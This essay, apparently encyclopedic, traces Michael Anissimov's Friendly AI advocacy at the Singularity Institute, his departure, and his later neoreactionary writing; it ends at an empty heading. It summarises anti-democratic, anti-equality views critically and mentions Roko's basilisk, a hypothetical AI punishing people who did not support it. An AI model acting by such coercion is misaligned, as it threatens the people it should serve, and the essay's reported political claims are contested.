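# Michael Anissimov's Departure from the Singularity Institute and His Later Public Views

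## What did Anissimov do and argue at the Singularity Institute?

Michael Anissimov, a writer on emerging technology, was media director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit that worked on making superhuman AI safe. In the 2000s he also ran a popular blog promoting transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. He left the institute around the time it changed its name in early 2013. He then wrote for More Right, a blog in a movement that rejects democracy and equality and that its adherents call neoreaction.

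Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist then aged 20, founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He hoped that safe advanced AI could do enormous good, according to the history *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Over the next few years he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute wanted what it called Friendly AI, meaning superhuman AI designed so that its goals are good for humanity. Yudkowsky developed the idea at book length in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001).

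The institute developed within the transhumanist community. Yudkowsky posted his early plans to transhumanist mailing lists, and the institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005. Transhumanists often discussed the Singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes hard to predict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was the figure journalists knew best, and many of his admirers looked forward to digital immortality by 2045. Yudkowsky's group thought the outcome depended on whether anyone solved the problem of Friendly AI first. From 2009 the institute also recruited through LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started that year. The rationalist community formed around it.

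In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it had bought the institute's annual conference. On 30 January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI now argues that further AI development will by default end in human extinction, and it calls for an international halt.

### Advocacy director, media director, blogger

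The institute announced Anissimov as its advocacy director in April 2004. In 2005, at age 21, he co-created the concept for the Singularity Summit, according to his biography at World Transformed. The Summit was first held at Stanford University in May 2006 and became the institute's yearly conference on AI and other future technologies. The institute hired him as media director in early 2009. The Timelines wiki does not specify whether he had left in between or only changed jobs.

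Anissimov co-organised the Summits from 2009 to 2012, according to a short biography on LessWrong, *Michael Anissimov*. The entry's edit history shows that an account in his name made the largest addition, so he is describing his own job. The World Transformed biography, which also reads like something a speaker supplies, lists press coverage the institute got during his tenure, including The New York Times, Scientific American and a front-page article in TIME. These claims are plausible, but a list of articles doesn't show how many of them he brought about.

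Anissimov also did more routine work, such as interviewing Luke Muehlhauser for the institute's website in September 2011. Muehlhauser was a newly hired researcher who became executive director two months later. Anissimov asked him at least thirty questions, including some about Friendly AI research, how the institute would use the $250,000 it had just raised, and what sort of researchers it wanted next (MIRI, 2011).

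Publicity mattered more to the institute than one might expect of a research organisation. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and donor to the institute, told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that he knew little of its research output. He thought its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place, and he also considered the Summit valuable. But when the institute sold the Summit, a commenter named Joshua Fox welcomed the news and said the Summit had always been "off-topic".

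Anissimov argued for his own views on Accelerating Future, the blog he started in 2006. The podcast page *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise* (Socrates, 2010; the name is the host's pseudonym) reports that the blog had received over six million visits by June 2010. The page also lists him as a fundraising director for the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential). In the podcast interview, he called the Singularity the biggest challenge facing humanity.

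### The case for Friendly AI

He made that claim at more length in a post titled "Yes, The Singularity is the Single Biggest Threat to Humanity". Munkittrick (2011) quoted several paragraphs of the post in *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity* to disagree with it.

The argument begins with the claim that human beings are probably not the most intelligent minds possible. An advanced AI would have advantages no person has: it could copy itself onto any available computer, work day and night, run experiments in parallel faster than human scientists could, and improve its own designs. Because of this last advantage, people at the institute expected AI to advance quickly once it got going. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that gets smarter also gets better at rewriting itself, so each improvement makes the next one easier. Anissimov mentions self-improvement only as one item in a list, and he gives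 no estimate in the quoted paragraphs of how long it would take.

He then argues that such power would not bring good behaviour with it. He says people take one another's wishes into account because they "happen to be programmed" to, and that common-sense morality is far more complex than it seems to the people who have it. Human preferences, he writes, "are not a magical mist" that could persuade any type of mind to respect us. A summary on Digital Podcast of his appearance on the C-Realm podcast includes the same two points, that human morality is contingent and that somebody therefore has to build friendliness in.

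Anissimov argues that an AI could do harm without malice, "simply by not taking our preferences into account". Humans need a particular atmosphere and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI that altered either one for its own purposes would kill everybody. Safety work therefore has to come first. If nobody does the hard work of programming morality into AI, he says, we will be "unpleasantly surprised" once the machines are more powerful than we are. He implies, but does not state, that by then it would be too late to correct them.

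Munkittrick, a bioethics writer, mostly disputed the point about power rather than the one about morality. He argued that an AI confined to computers could not do physical work and would need mines, factories and power stations, all of which people run. Answering readers on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Munkittrick added that Anissimov's argument relied on a "hard takeoff", a jump from ordinary AI to overwhelming power so fast that nobody could intervene. One reader replied that Anissimov had said nothing about speed, and that an AI with the wrong goals is a threat whether it takes days or years to gain power. The quoted paragraphs support the reader. The same reader suggested that an AI could earn money online and pay people to do physical work for it. Munkittrick allowed that a world full of networked robots would pose a different kind of threat, much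 further off, but this seems only to postpone the disagreement.

Anissimov was still arguing for Friendly AI shortly before he left the institute. Adam A. Ford interviewed him in November 2012 about progress towards safe AI. The date comes from a web copy headed *Michael anissimov biography*. The topics included why anyone should make Friendly AI and whether a hard takeoff could happen unintentionally.

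### Progress, politics and control

His writing about technology in general was more cheerful, at least in 2009. The critic Dale Carrico used to mock transhumanists for wanting "superlongevity, superintelligence, and superabundance". Anissimov said he openly embraced all three in a post that Carrico reproduced and attacked in Amor Mundi's *achievement of superlative futurology* (2009). He wrote that they would be very hard to achieve but were "seemingly inevitable as long as civilization continues to progress", unless people blew themselves up or a global fundamentalist dictatorship took over. He thought any one of the three would improve life for everyone on Earth, and that the way to get a technology to everyone was to start by getting it to someone.

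That last remark is the closest he comes to a view on equality. He accepts that some people will have the benefits before others, and justifies this by the benefit to all. Anissimov took progress to be the normal course of things unless a catastrophe interrupted it. Verdoux (2009), however, argued in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* that a transhumanist could deny that history shows any progress and still consider the pursuit of enhancement a moral imperative.

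Anissimov wrote a darker post in 2010, after malware infected his site. The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, quoted it on its blog Futurisms. Anissimov wrote that there were no rules for billions of years, and that the relative order and safety of the modern West was "an aberration". He said the last century had gone badly for the weak, and called Hitler and Stalin "goofballs and amateurs" compared with the new kinds of intelligence and charisma that technology would make possible. In retrospect, he argued, what would matter was whether the transition "went well for the weaker ambient entities involved in it".

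The line about order is weak evidence that Anissimov already held his later political views. In context, it expresses a worry about what the strong will do to the weak, and less than a year earlier he had put dictatorship on his short list of disasters. Neither post defends or attacks democracy.

Carrico thought transhumanists in general were avoiding politics. He saw politics as the task of reconciling people's incompatible aims, and the promise of superabundance as a way of wishing that task away. The complaint fits these posts fairly well, since they discuss at length how to make powerful technology safe but include almost nothing about who should be in charge of it.

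Yudkowsky had published a proposal on that question in 2004, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act where those wishes agree. The programmers could not write in their own preferences. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky describes one of his own hopes for the future and says he is "barred from programming any such consideration directly into a Friendly AI". The usual objection was that the scheme might not be feasible, because a program that keeps rewriting itself might not keep its original goals.

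In the posts that Munkittrick, Carrico and The New Atlantis quote, Anissimov neither endorses nor rejects coherent extrapolated volition. He says that somebody must program human preferences into AI, but not whose preferences or how to settle conflicts between them. His work for the institute is weak evidence that he accepted its founder's answer to these questions.

### The argument with Futurisms

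Futurisms had been criticising transhumanists since 2009. Its main authors were the political scientist Charles Rubin and the software developer Ari Schulman. The New Atlantis' *introducing futurisms* says they started it because human life could be "disruptively transformed" even if only a few of the futurists' wishes came true.

Anissimov's first reply was poor. He treated the critics as religious people who "want the same damn thing" as transhumanists, immortality, but expected to get it by magic. The New Atlantis' *looking for serious debate* answered that calling an argument religious does not refute it, and that nobody at Futurisms had appealed to paradise. In the comments beneath that post, on 29 November 2009, a writer who is evidently Anissimov agreed that his post was no refutation and said he had not yet read anything on the blog that stuck in his mind. But he still maintained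 that religious commitments shape people's moral judgements even when they don't mention them. In a further comment, the writer, probably Anissimov again, asked whether the critics wanted to ban all enhancement or just regulate it carefully, and favoured some version of regulation.

He apparently did read them. A later Futurisms post on The New Atlantis reports that Anissimov had described a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking and credited the blog, particularly an essay by Rubin, with prompting him to do so. The post does not explain the problem, but it notes in an amused tone that he still found it "unacceptable" that rifle bullets damage human tissue.

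The tone worsened again in 2010, when Futurisms mocked the malware on his site. Anissimov answered that he always stressed that technology fails, and that transhumanism alone drew attention to technologies whose failure could mean extinction. Futurisms replied that transhumanists were also the ones promoting those technologies. It argued that people like Anissimov and Yudkowsky gave other transhumanists an excuse to go on wanting the products, because they could say someone was handling the risks. The blog's example was a geoengineering post in which Anissimov had cheered the idea of deliberately warming the planet. He then deleted the post over the possibility of a catastrophic methane release.

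This is unkind, but there is some truth in it about how he changed his mind. He would give up a particular scheme once he saw a danger in it, and he could be severe with his own side. Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd* (2010) reported with approval that in October 2010 he told transhumanists who were waiting for technology to save them to go for a run or a hike. Futurisms complained that he never considered whether the whole project might be a mistake.

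Futurisms, on The New Atlantis, also objected on technical grounds that nobody who understands software verification would believe that one could guarantee the behaviour of a highly complex program, least of all behaviour as sophisticated as being friendly. That is a strong point against a promise of guaranteed safety. Anissimov, however, argued that good behaviour is difficult to get and will not come by itself, and if it is even more difficult than he supposed, the danger he described is greater. How to respond to that danger depends on whether people can decline to build such machines. Futurisms insisted that they can, and that calling the machines inevitable is a way of escaping responsibility for the choice. Anissimov had called superintelligence "seemingly inevitable" the year before, and for someone who believes that, working on Friendly AI is the cautious option.

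## When did he leave, and what is known about why?

Anissimov left the Singularity Institute in January 2013. In the *March Newsletter* (2013), dated 7 March, executive director Luke Muehlhauser wrote that he left because Singularity University had bought the Summit and the institute, by then called MIRI, had made "some major changes" to its public communications strategy. A 2017 magazine essay blames a hostile workplace instead but offers no evidence, and the events of that winter fit MIRI's account much better.

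### The winter of 2012–13

The institute held its last Summit on 13 and 14 October 2012, according to Timelines. A month later it brought four people to its Berkeley office for a week to work on the mathematics of Friendly AI. The week was mostly a test of how large such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable, but the participants thought they had produced enough material for one to three papers.

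The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) opens with Muehlhauser's announcement of the biggest change in the institute's operations since 2006. He wrote that the institute had largely been building a movement for twelve years, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. It now had enough supporters to find researchers among them, he said, and would spend a much larger share of its money on research. His slogan was "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". A separate Center for Applied Rationality had already taken over rationality training. The sale of the Summit also committed the institute to changing its name, to reduce confusion with the buyer.

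Anissimov was still media director at this point, and the newsletter summarises two of his recent blog posts. One answered the biologist P.Z. Myers, who had said that nobody could ever copy a brain into a computer. Anissimov conceded that Myers was right about scanning a live brain with current technology, but said that other ways of scanning were still possible. The other answered the writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued that some research has to wait for slow processes such as cell metabolism, however clever the researcher. Anissimov replied, as he usually did, that experiments could be run quickly and in parallel, and added that a smarter mind could break problems into parts.

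Anissimov left sometime in January 2013. The organisation was renamed MIRI only at the end of that month, so he probably never worked there under that name, although later writers usually call him a former media director of MIRI. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), sent on 9 January, Muehlhauser told donors that most of the money from the Summit would go into a special fund for Friendly AI researchers, and that none of that fund would pay for daily operations.

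The changes continued after he left. On 28 February, MIRI (2013) opened a new website designed to reflect its recent shift away from "movement-building". In April, Muehlhauser published a strategy of putting less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics. In a newsletter five days later, MIRI (2013) told its supporters that after years of raising awareness it had finally become a research institute.

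### Redundancy or hostility?

Muehlhauser's explanation is specific enough to compare with these events. Anissimov had worked on the Summit, which the institute had sold, and on publicity, which it was cutting back. The institute had reserved most of the sale proceeds for people who did mathematics. Other staff left too. Amy Willey Labenz, the Summit's executive producer from 2010 to 2012, left around the time of the sale, according to Timelines. In April MIRI announced that its executive assistant was leaving because a research organisation had different operational needs.

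Muehlhauser would hardly have aired a quarrel about politics in a farewell notice, but he went further than politeness required. He wrote that Anissimov still supported the mission and was still volunteering for MIRI, which people in a small community could easily have contradicted if it were false. He also thanked Anissimov for teaching him the organisation's history and culture when Muehlhauser was new, and for taking on its public communications unasked because he saw that nobody else was doing it.

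It is unclear from the notice whether Anissimov resigned or lost his job. He does not seem to have explained his departure publicly, so the only explanation comes from MIRI.

Viewpoint Magazine's *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017), an essay on AI and neoreaction, gives the rival explanation in a single clause: "Given the hostile work environment, Anissimov left MIRI in 2013." The essay names no colleague or document as a source and quotes nothing from Anissimov about it. The sentence immediately follows a quotation in which Yudkowsky calls himself "actively hostile to neoreaction". The most natural reading is that the writer inferred a hostile workplace from the founder's hostility, or repeated the word "hostile" as a dry joke.

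The dates also weaken the inference. Viewpoint Magazine does not say when Yudkowsky wrote those words. RationalWiki's *Neoreactionary movement*, a mocking article useful mainly for its footnotes, says Yudkowsky repudiated neoreaction by citing a long critique of it by the blogger Scott Alexander. The critique appeared in October 2013, nine months after Anissimov had left. A repudiation that cites it must be later still, so it is poor evidence of what the office was like in 2012.

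Anissimov's politics may still have made him unwelcome, or he may have expected that they would. In November 2012 someone started a thread on LessWrong asking why Mencius Moldbug was so popular there. Moldbug was the pen name of Curtis Yarvin, the software engineer whose blog started the neoreactionary movement. The thread doesn't show what Anissimov's colleagues knew of his opinions or whether they minded, and they were apparently happy to keep him as a volunteer. The claim that he left a hostile workplace is unsupported, though it hasn't been disproved. His job disappeared, which seems enough to explain why he left.

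### How More Right began

Viewpoint Magazine also says that Anissimov, after leaving, "opened a competing forum" called More Right. This is misleading about both the site and its origins. More Right was a group blog and hardly a forum, since its authors closed comments except in a monthly open thread and asked readers to email anything else.

Anissimov did not start the project alone. Its most visible founder was a LessWrong user known as Konkvistador. He had talked about the project more than anyone else, and he seems to have handled the early editorial decisions, such as letting another contributor move four posts to his own new blog.

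According to More Right's description of itself, the blog grew out of correspondence in late 2012 among like-minded people who had begun by reading cognitive science on the failings of human reasoning and ended up with nineteenth-century gentlemen who denounced democracy. If that is accurate, the correspondence began while Anissimov still had his job, so the blog can't have been simply a reaction to losing it. It is not known whether he took part from the start. If he did, he was discussing these ideas in private during the same months that he was answering Myers and Kelly on the institute's behalf.

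The blog's exact launch date is also uncertain, but it was running by 23 May 2013, when Anissimov published a post on reconciling transhumanism with neoreaction. This is the earliest post from the site in RationalWiki's footnotes, though it may not have been his first. It appeared about four months after he left the institute and eleven weeks after Muehlhauser described him as a volunteer.

He became the blog's best-known author over the following winter. In November 2013 the journalist Klint Finley introduced neoreaction to a wider public in an article for TechCrunch, a technology news site. A copy posted to a forum as *rise of the neo reactionaries* lists Anissimov and the philosopher Nick Land among the bloggers who had begun to call themselves neoreactionary. In December Anissimov published a set of principles on More Right that he presented as the core of reactionary thought in general.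 Two months later he debated neoreaction on video with the economist Noah Smith. Alexander, who had often argued with him, discussed the debate in Slate Star Codex's *Blogging The Anissimov* (2014) and called him "a sort of spokesperson for neoreaction".

Alexander also called him the "author" of More Right, which was shorthand, since the blog still had several authors. Descriptions like this may be why he later got credit for founding it. One of his co-authors soon disagreed with him in public.

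### The quarrel over membership

In late May 2014 Anissimov published "The Purpose of Reactionaries", a post about the kind of person who did not belong in the movement. He evidently had somebody in mind but did not name them. By 28 May another neoreactionary blogger, Nick B. Steves, had published "strictures" on the post. On 30 May a More Right author who wrote as Nyan Sandwich replied on that site in "Pushback on 'The Purpose of Reactionaries' and Social Conservatism". Going by the title, the two men disagreed about how far a neoreactionary had to be a social conservative, as well as about the particular case.

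Anissimov did not back down, and on 2 June he identified his target in a post called "The Kind of People Who Should Be Nowhere Near Neoreaction". RationalWiki, which preserves the titles and dates of these posts, calls this an attempted purge. That is an opponent's description, but the post's title supports it. RationalWiki also notes that the person has consistently denied being a neoreactionary.

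Neoreaction was a loose collection of blogs with no formal membership, so Anissimov could not expel anyone. He could only say who belonged and hope that others would accept his judgment, and in this case even a co-author did not accept it.

More Right continued after the quarrel. Nyan Sandwich was still posting there in October 2014, when he used the blog to announce Phalanx, an in-person club meant to cultivate what he called masculine virtue. More Right broke up the following spring, and nothing shows that the previous year's quarrel caused it.

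### The Hestia Society's statement and the end of the blog

On 16 May 2015 Anissimov posted about a series on More Right called "Neoreactionary Accomplishments". According to RationalWiki, its first six parts listed blogging and the next four listed blogging about hypothetical forms of government. Within a week, the movement's other leading figures had turned on him. The Hestia Society for Social Research, a neoreactionary organisation, published an "Official Statement on the Leadership of NRx", archived on 23 May. RationalWiki describes the statement as purging Anissimov and claiming ownership of the word "neoreaction".

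Alexander wrote in his monthly collection of links on Slate Star Codex that leading neoreactionaries had formed a council to guide the movement, and that its first action was "to exile Michael Anissimov (really)". He added that Konkvistador, Nyan, Athrelon and Erik had left More Right. Neither he nor RationalWiki gives the society's reasons.

The council had no more power to expel people than Anissimov had had in 2014, and it is unclear how many people accepted its authority. One lukewarm response came from the Sydney Traditionalist Forum, an Australian group on what it calls the dissident right, which had been a "fellow organisation" of the Hestia Society since January. In *A Statement on Recent Developments in the Neoreactionary Online Community*, published around 30 May 2015, the forum regretted some "unfortunate infighting" and wished the society well. It said it had only a limited understanding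 of the dispute and took no side. It had learned of the society's plans from a podcast. It also mentioned, without apparent embarrassment, that earlier that year it had published a quotation from Anissimov's new book, *A Critique of Democracy*, to promote reactionary writing it considered promising.

The departures probably hurt Anissimov more than the statement did. More Right lost Konkvistador, who had done the most to announce the blog, and the co-author who had argued with Anissimov in 2014, and with them most of what made it a group blog. That they left and he stayed suggests that he controlled the site by then.

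By 21 June 2015, the page for the "Accomplishments" series on More Right returned an error message. This does not prove that the whole site had closed, since Anissimov may just have changed his mind about the series. The site had closed by March 2017, when Viewpoint Magazine described it as defunct.

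## What changed in his views on technology, progress and AI risk?

Anissimov's views on who should have powerful technology changed far more than his views on the technology itself. In 2013 he still thought that human enhancement was coming and could go terribly wrong. But the danger he now wrote about most was ordinary people having powerful technology, and he proposed an aristocracy as the remedy.

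More Right is gone, but the e-book *Neoreactionary Canon* reprints several of Anissimov's posts from it in full. The e-book follows a reading list that the blogger Bryce Laliberte drew up in January 2014, and its compiler says the text is unchanged. Readers can therefore check critics' accounts of those posts against the text.

### The political position

Anissimov gave his most compact summary of his politics on 13 December 2013, in a post that circulated under slightly different titles, including "Principles of Reactionary Thought". The copy in *Neoreactionary Canon* lists five premises: right is right and left is wrong; hierarchy is basically a good idea; traditional sex roles are basically a good idea; libertarianism is foolish, which he puts more crudely; and democracy is "irredeemably flawed and we need to do away with it". He says that anyone who rejects even one of these is almost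 certainly not a reactionary.

That copy lacks the post's best-known line, "We reject equality in all its forms," which RationalWiki quotes in *Neoreactionary movement*. By July 2014 Anissimov had added it to the top of the list as a sixth premise. He had originally said he was stopping at five because he wanted the list to be exhaustive, so he apparently changed his mind. The addition makes explicit what his defence of hierarchy already implied.

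That defence comes mostly from Julius Evola, a far-right Italian philosopher. Anissimov objects to totalitarian hierarchies, which he says turn men into "cogs in a machine". He wants what Evola called an organic state, in which each person has a different rank and different rights. He claims that life at the bottom of such a society would be better and more interesting than it is now, but defers his reasons. On sex roles, he says that men have evolved to respect other men who go out and do masculine things, and that no amount of propaganda will change this. He offers hardly any argument about democracy, and refers the reader to a book by the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe.

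The list works better as a test of who belongs in the movement than as an argument, which fits the quarrel over membership he started six months later. It doesn't mention technology, even though he had spent years worrying about superhuman AI.

### From nanofactories to aristocrats

Anissimov had explained the connection earlier, in "Reconciling Transhumanism and Neoreaction", posted on 23 May 2013. He wrote that people on both sides kept asking how he could hold the two views together, so his politics were evidently already known. He said he had embraced neoreaction after long thought about the consequences of transhumanism, helped by some "gentle reactionary nudging by Mencius Moldbug". He did not mention his old job or leaving it.

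Anissimov starts from the premise that widespread human enhancement will happen unless all-out nuclear war or a "global totalitarian Luddite regime" prevents it. He argues that cultures with better weapons, faster reproduction and stronger economies tend to replace others, so a country that refused to enhance its people would lose to one that enhanced its own. He says a worldwide ban might hold for a while, but in the long run it would be no easier to enforce than a ban on electricity.

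He has in mind molecular manufacturing, which means building objects atom by atom. A nanofactory, a machine that does this, could produce very strong, light materials and very powerful small motors, and might make its own weight in goods in as little as 15 hours. Anissimov guessed that nanofactories would arrive around 2060, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and admitted that the choice was arbitrary. His main evidence that they are possible is that living cells already assemble proteins. This is a reasonable argument for some sort of molecular machinery, but a much weaker one for machines that could build the diamond mansions he also mentions.

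He then asks what people would do with them. His examples include robot mosquitoes for untraceable assassinations, gangsters with artificial muscles a hundred times stronger than steel, and basement centrifuges for enriching nuclear fuel. He was pleased that someone had 3D-printed a gun, because it gave the public a first glimpse of what he had feared since 2001: "Unrestrained technological power in the hands of the masses."

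Anissimov says common people "tend to think only for themselves" and have trouble feeling responsible for affairs of state. He argues that somebody will become enormously powerful whatever anyone does, so it should be a small group whose members have good morals and have prepared for the role since youth. He asks whether the reader would rather risk misuse by some of a thousand leaders or accept the certainty of misuse by some of a billion people. He calls his answer "essentially reinstituting an aristocracy".

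RationalWiki's hostile summary in *Neoreactionary movement* gets most of this right, including the contempt for the masses. But it says Anissimov thought only an elite could be trusted, and omits his concession that the thousand leaders might do damage too. It also says he argued that the Singularity follows from current technology, but in the essay he mentions the Singularity only to say that other transhumanists are wrong to count on it.

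### Would fewer hands be safer?

The best part of the argument is about the danger of mass access. If one person with a cheap machine could kill millions, it would hardly matter that nearly everybody is decent. If each owner independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of n owners does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, a billion owners would cause about a thousand catastrophes a year, while a thousand owners would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of causing any.

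That is still close to 10 per cent over a century, and it assumes that the leaders are as harmless as the average citizen. If each leader has a one in a thousand chance a year of doing something catastrophic, the yearly risk for the group rises to 63 per cent. People who seek or inherit supreme power might well be worse than average, since they have rivals to defeat and subjects to keep down. So the case depends on the quality of the leaders, which Anissimov partly recognises by spending so much of the essay on their upbringing.

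Three weeks earlier he had been less confident about such people. In "Transhumanism and Palingenesis" (palingenesis means rebirth), dated 1 May 2013 in *Neoreactionary Canon*, he asked what would happen if a small group obtained a "miracle technology". He wrote that rule by a monarch or a traditional elite "offers the greatest variance in outcomes", because everything depends on the designs of one person or a few. That variance is a serious drawback for someone trying to avoid the worst case. The date also shows that More Right was running earlier in May than the essay on reconciling the two views suggests.

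In the same post, Anissimov uses the Khmer Rouge to show that tiny groups can take over a country. He describes them as having grown from a few dozen students in Paris who became the best-educated leaders in the history of Asian communism. The example is awkward for him because they killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population, which shows that education doesn't make a ruling group safe. He also wants his aristocrats to have moral training and supportive families, but the Khmer Rouge had strong moral convictions too.

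Anissimov names several things that would restrain the rulers. They would hold office for a long time and put their own names to their decisions, so they would care about their reputations and the distant future. They would be related to one another, as European royalty were, and therefore less inclined to fight to the death. An official who failed could lose his post, but Anissimov doesn't say who could remove the monarch. His claims about how monarchies have behaved became the main target of Scott Alexander's reply.

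Kings needed soldiers who would obey them and subjects who would pay taxes, and both could refuse. A ruler with nanofactories and swarms of tiny robots would need neither. The technology that makes Anissimov afraid of the public would also remove most of what used to restrain aristocrats. He had noticed something close to this on 1 May, when he wrote that people can use helpful technology to oppress others "if only through selective distribution", but by 23 May he was recommending selective distribution.

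Anissimov also contradicts himself within the later essay. In the first half, he argues that no country could limit enhancement to its soldiers for long unless it conquered the planet, because a rival would enhance its civilians and make them hundreds of times more productive. In the second half, he wants a few people to keep control of the machines. By his own reasoning, a country that did this would fall behind one that didn't. He could answer that the rulers would hand out the enhancements and keep the nanofactories, and he does speak of restricting the "means of production". But that would not prevent one of the horrors he lists, superhumanly strong gangsters, because they would need only the enhancements.

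Restricting nanofactories to a few people doesn't require an aristocracy. Democracies already forbid private citizens to own nuclear weapons. *Military Nanotechnology*, the book Anissimov recommends most warmly in the essay, proposes arms control, including a ban on combat robots smaller than about 20 to 50 centimetres. He says enforcing this would take much more surveillance and more authority from above, and he would give up some privacy for it. That may be true, but it only justifies strong inspectors. Apart from his low opinion of voters, he gives no reason why they could not appoint these inspectors, and he doesn't explain how the new aristocracy would come to power.

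### The missing AI problem

None of this does much to reduce the danger Anissimov used to write about, a superhuman AI built before anyone knows how to give it human morality. A well-bred elite would face the same technical problem as anyone else, because a monarch's morality is as hard to write down as any other person's. If members of that elite built an AI with the wrong goals, their sense of duty would not change those goals.

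Fewer developers might still help a little, since they could spend more time on safety and would more easily agree to halt. But this works only if there is a single elite or the elites trust one another. Anissimov expected nations to compete so fiercely that none could risk holding back.

He mentions Friendly AI once in the essay, when he suggests why most transhumanists are not reactionaries. Either they haven't read enough about molecular manufacturing, or they "mistakenly think" that Friendly AI or a Singularity like Kurzweil's will arrive "in time to save the day". He had still been volunteering for MIRI in March, and he does not say in May that its work is useless or that an unfriendly AI would be harmless. But he now treats Friendly AI as a possible but unreliable rescue from nanotechnology. He used to treat it as the answer to a danger created by AI itself.

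His own dates give little support to the idea that safe AI would come too late. On 1 May he had estimated that machines would reach general intelligence around 2056, four years before his central guess for nanofactories. If we take 2056 as fixed and treat his spread for nanofactories as a normal distribution, nanofactories have about a 40 per cent chance of coming first. Safe AI might take longer than the first general AI, but he doesn't argue this.

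The 2056 figure is flimsy in any case. Anissimov reasoned that evolution took over ten million years to produce general intelligence in early humans and their relatives, and that people invent things much faster than evolution does. He used a ratio of 100,000 to 1, based on the history of flight, and so allowed a century from the first attempts in the 1950s. He had also compared human farming with that of leafcutter ants, which gave a ratio of only 8,000 to 1. With that ratio, AI would arrive after the year 3200. He considered a similar ratio but set it aside because the result seemed "a bit of a long estimate".

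### What he kept and what he gave up

The record shows a large change of emphasis in his views on the danger of AI, but no explicit retraction. In the post of 1 May 2013, AI is one of several candidates for the miracle technology, along with molecular manufacturing, intelligence enhancement and copying brains into computers. He imagines it as something like an oracle that provides "superintelligent solutions to problems". In his account, what happens next depends on its owners' politics. He seems to assume that the machine will do as they wish, an assumption he used to say nobody should make.

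He also tried to calculate which type of government would get the technology. He gave liberal democracy ten "tech points" per head, communism three and strong central rulers one, and said that multiplying by population gave chances of 71, 22 and 7 per cent. But those percentages come from the points alone, so he seems to have forgotten the populations. With his figures of 2.6 billion people for democracy, 1.4 billion for communism and 3 billion for strong rulers, the chances are about 78, 13 and 9 per cent. He called the numbers rough, and in both versions the type of government he preferred was the least likely to get the technology.

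Anissimov's belief in technological progress hardly changed. He called such progress "seemingly inevitable" in 2009 and "inevitable" in the essay of 23 May 2013, with nearly the same two exceptions, dictatorship and self-destruction. He also kept his old complaint about bullets, and now looked forward to "stopping bullets with our teeth".

By 2013 he thought that things had already gone wrong, and that the equality and democracy many people count as progress were part of the reason. The darker passages in his 2009 and 2010 writing had been about what might happen later. Slate Star Codex's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013) quotes him as saying that reactionaries see present society "in a state of severe decline", with crime, suicide, debt and falling civic participation among his examples. On 1 May he wrote that technology "sometimes makes the world worse", and blamed the internet for the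 loss of casual conversation.

His attitude to religion softened at about the same time. According to The New Atlantis, he once quoted with approval an article dismissing all prominent opponents of transhumanism as religious. In 2013 he wanted the ruling few to have "moral and spiritual values", and wrote respectfully of the "sacred responsibility" of powerful men in the past. This suggests that he now valued tradition for the kind of people he thought it produced, though he may not have become a believer.

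Anissimov's plainest reversal was about who should control technology. In 2009 he accepted that a few people would get new technology first, because he saw this as the way to get it to everyone. In 2013 he wanted the most powerful machines to stay "in the hands of a responsible few". He had apparently already favoured some regulation in 2009, but regulating a product that everyone may eventually buy is very different from reserving the means of making it for a hereditary class.

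It is harder to say whether he changed his mind about whose interests count. In 2010 he had hoped that the coming transition would go well for its "weaker ambient entities". Three years later he still justified his proposals as a way to help the human species survive, and he claimed that hierarchy was good for those at the bottom. He allowed that a world dominated by liberal democracy "might do a lot of good" for poor countries, though it might also make them dependent. So he could say that he cared about the same people as before and had only lost faith in their judgment. But that loss of faith matters a great deal in practice, because an aristocrat who misjudges what is good for his subjects has nobody to correct him, whereas Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would at least have consulted everyone's wishes.

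### The basilisk and the books

Anissimov still had some interest in superhuman AI. On 17 December 2013, four days after he published his political premises, he commented on a post by Nick Land: "People are being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously." The quotation survives in a footnote to *Neoreactionary movement*.

He was referring to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment named after the LessWrong user who proposed it. In the version IFLScience quotes, Roko suggested that even a benevolent future AI might have committed to punishing people who knew about existential risks but did not give all their spare income to reducing them, so merely learning of the idea could put a person in danger.

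Anissimov may have meant that such an AI was likely, or only that the argument needed a proper answer. Viewpoint Magazine treats the basilisk as central to the origins of neoreaction, but this one comment is weak evidence for that in his case, since he did not use the idea in either of his long essays on technology and politics. The comment does show that he still thought a future AI might have aims of its own that people should worry about, which is closer to his old view than the obedient oracle of 1 May was.

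His books cover both of his subjects. *Our Accelerating Future* echoes the name of his old transhumanist blog, while *A Critique of Democracy* belongs to his neoreactionary period. The description of a third book, *Idaho Project*, calls it white nationalist. The premises of December 2013 don't mention race. If Anissimov wrote or approved that description, he had moved a long way from his 2009 hope of improving life for everyone on Earth.

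The basilisk comment is the latest dated remark on AI that can be clearly traced to him. He may well have said more since 2015, especially after chatbots became popular in late 2022, but no statement from those years can be traced to him as clearly. It is therefore unclear whether he would now put AI ahead of nanotechnology again. His 2013 argument depended on nanofactories becoming the urgent problem first, but AI has advanced much faster than nanofactories.

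## How did rationalists and transhumanists respond?

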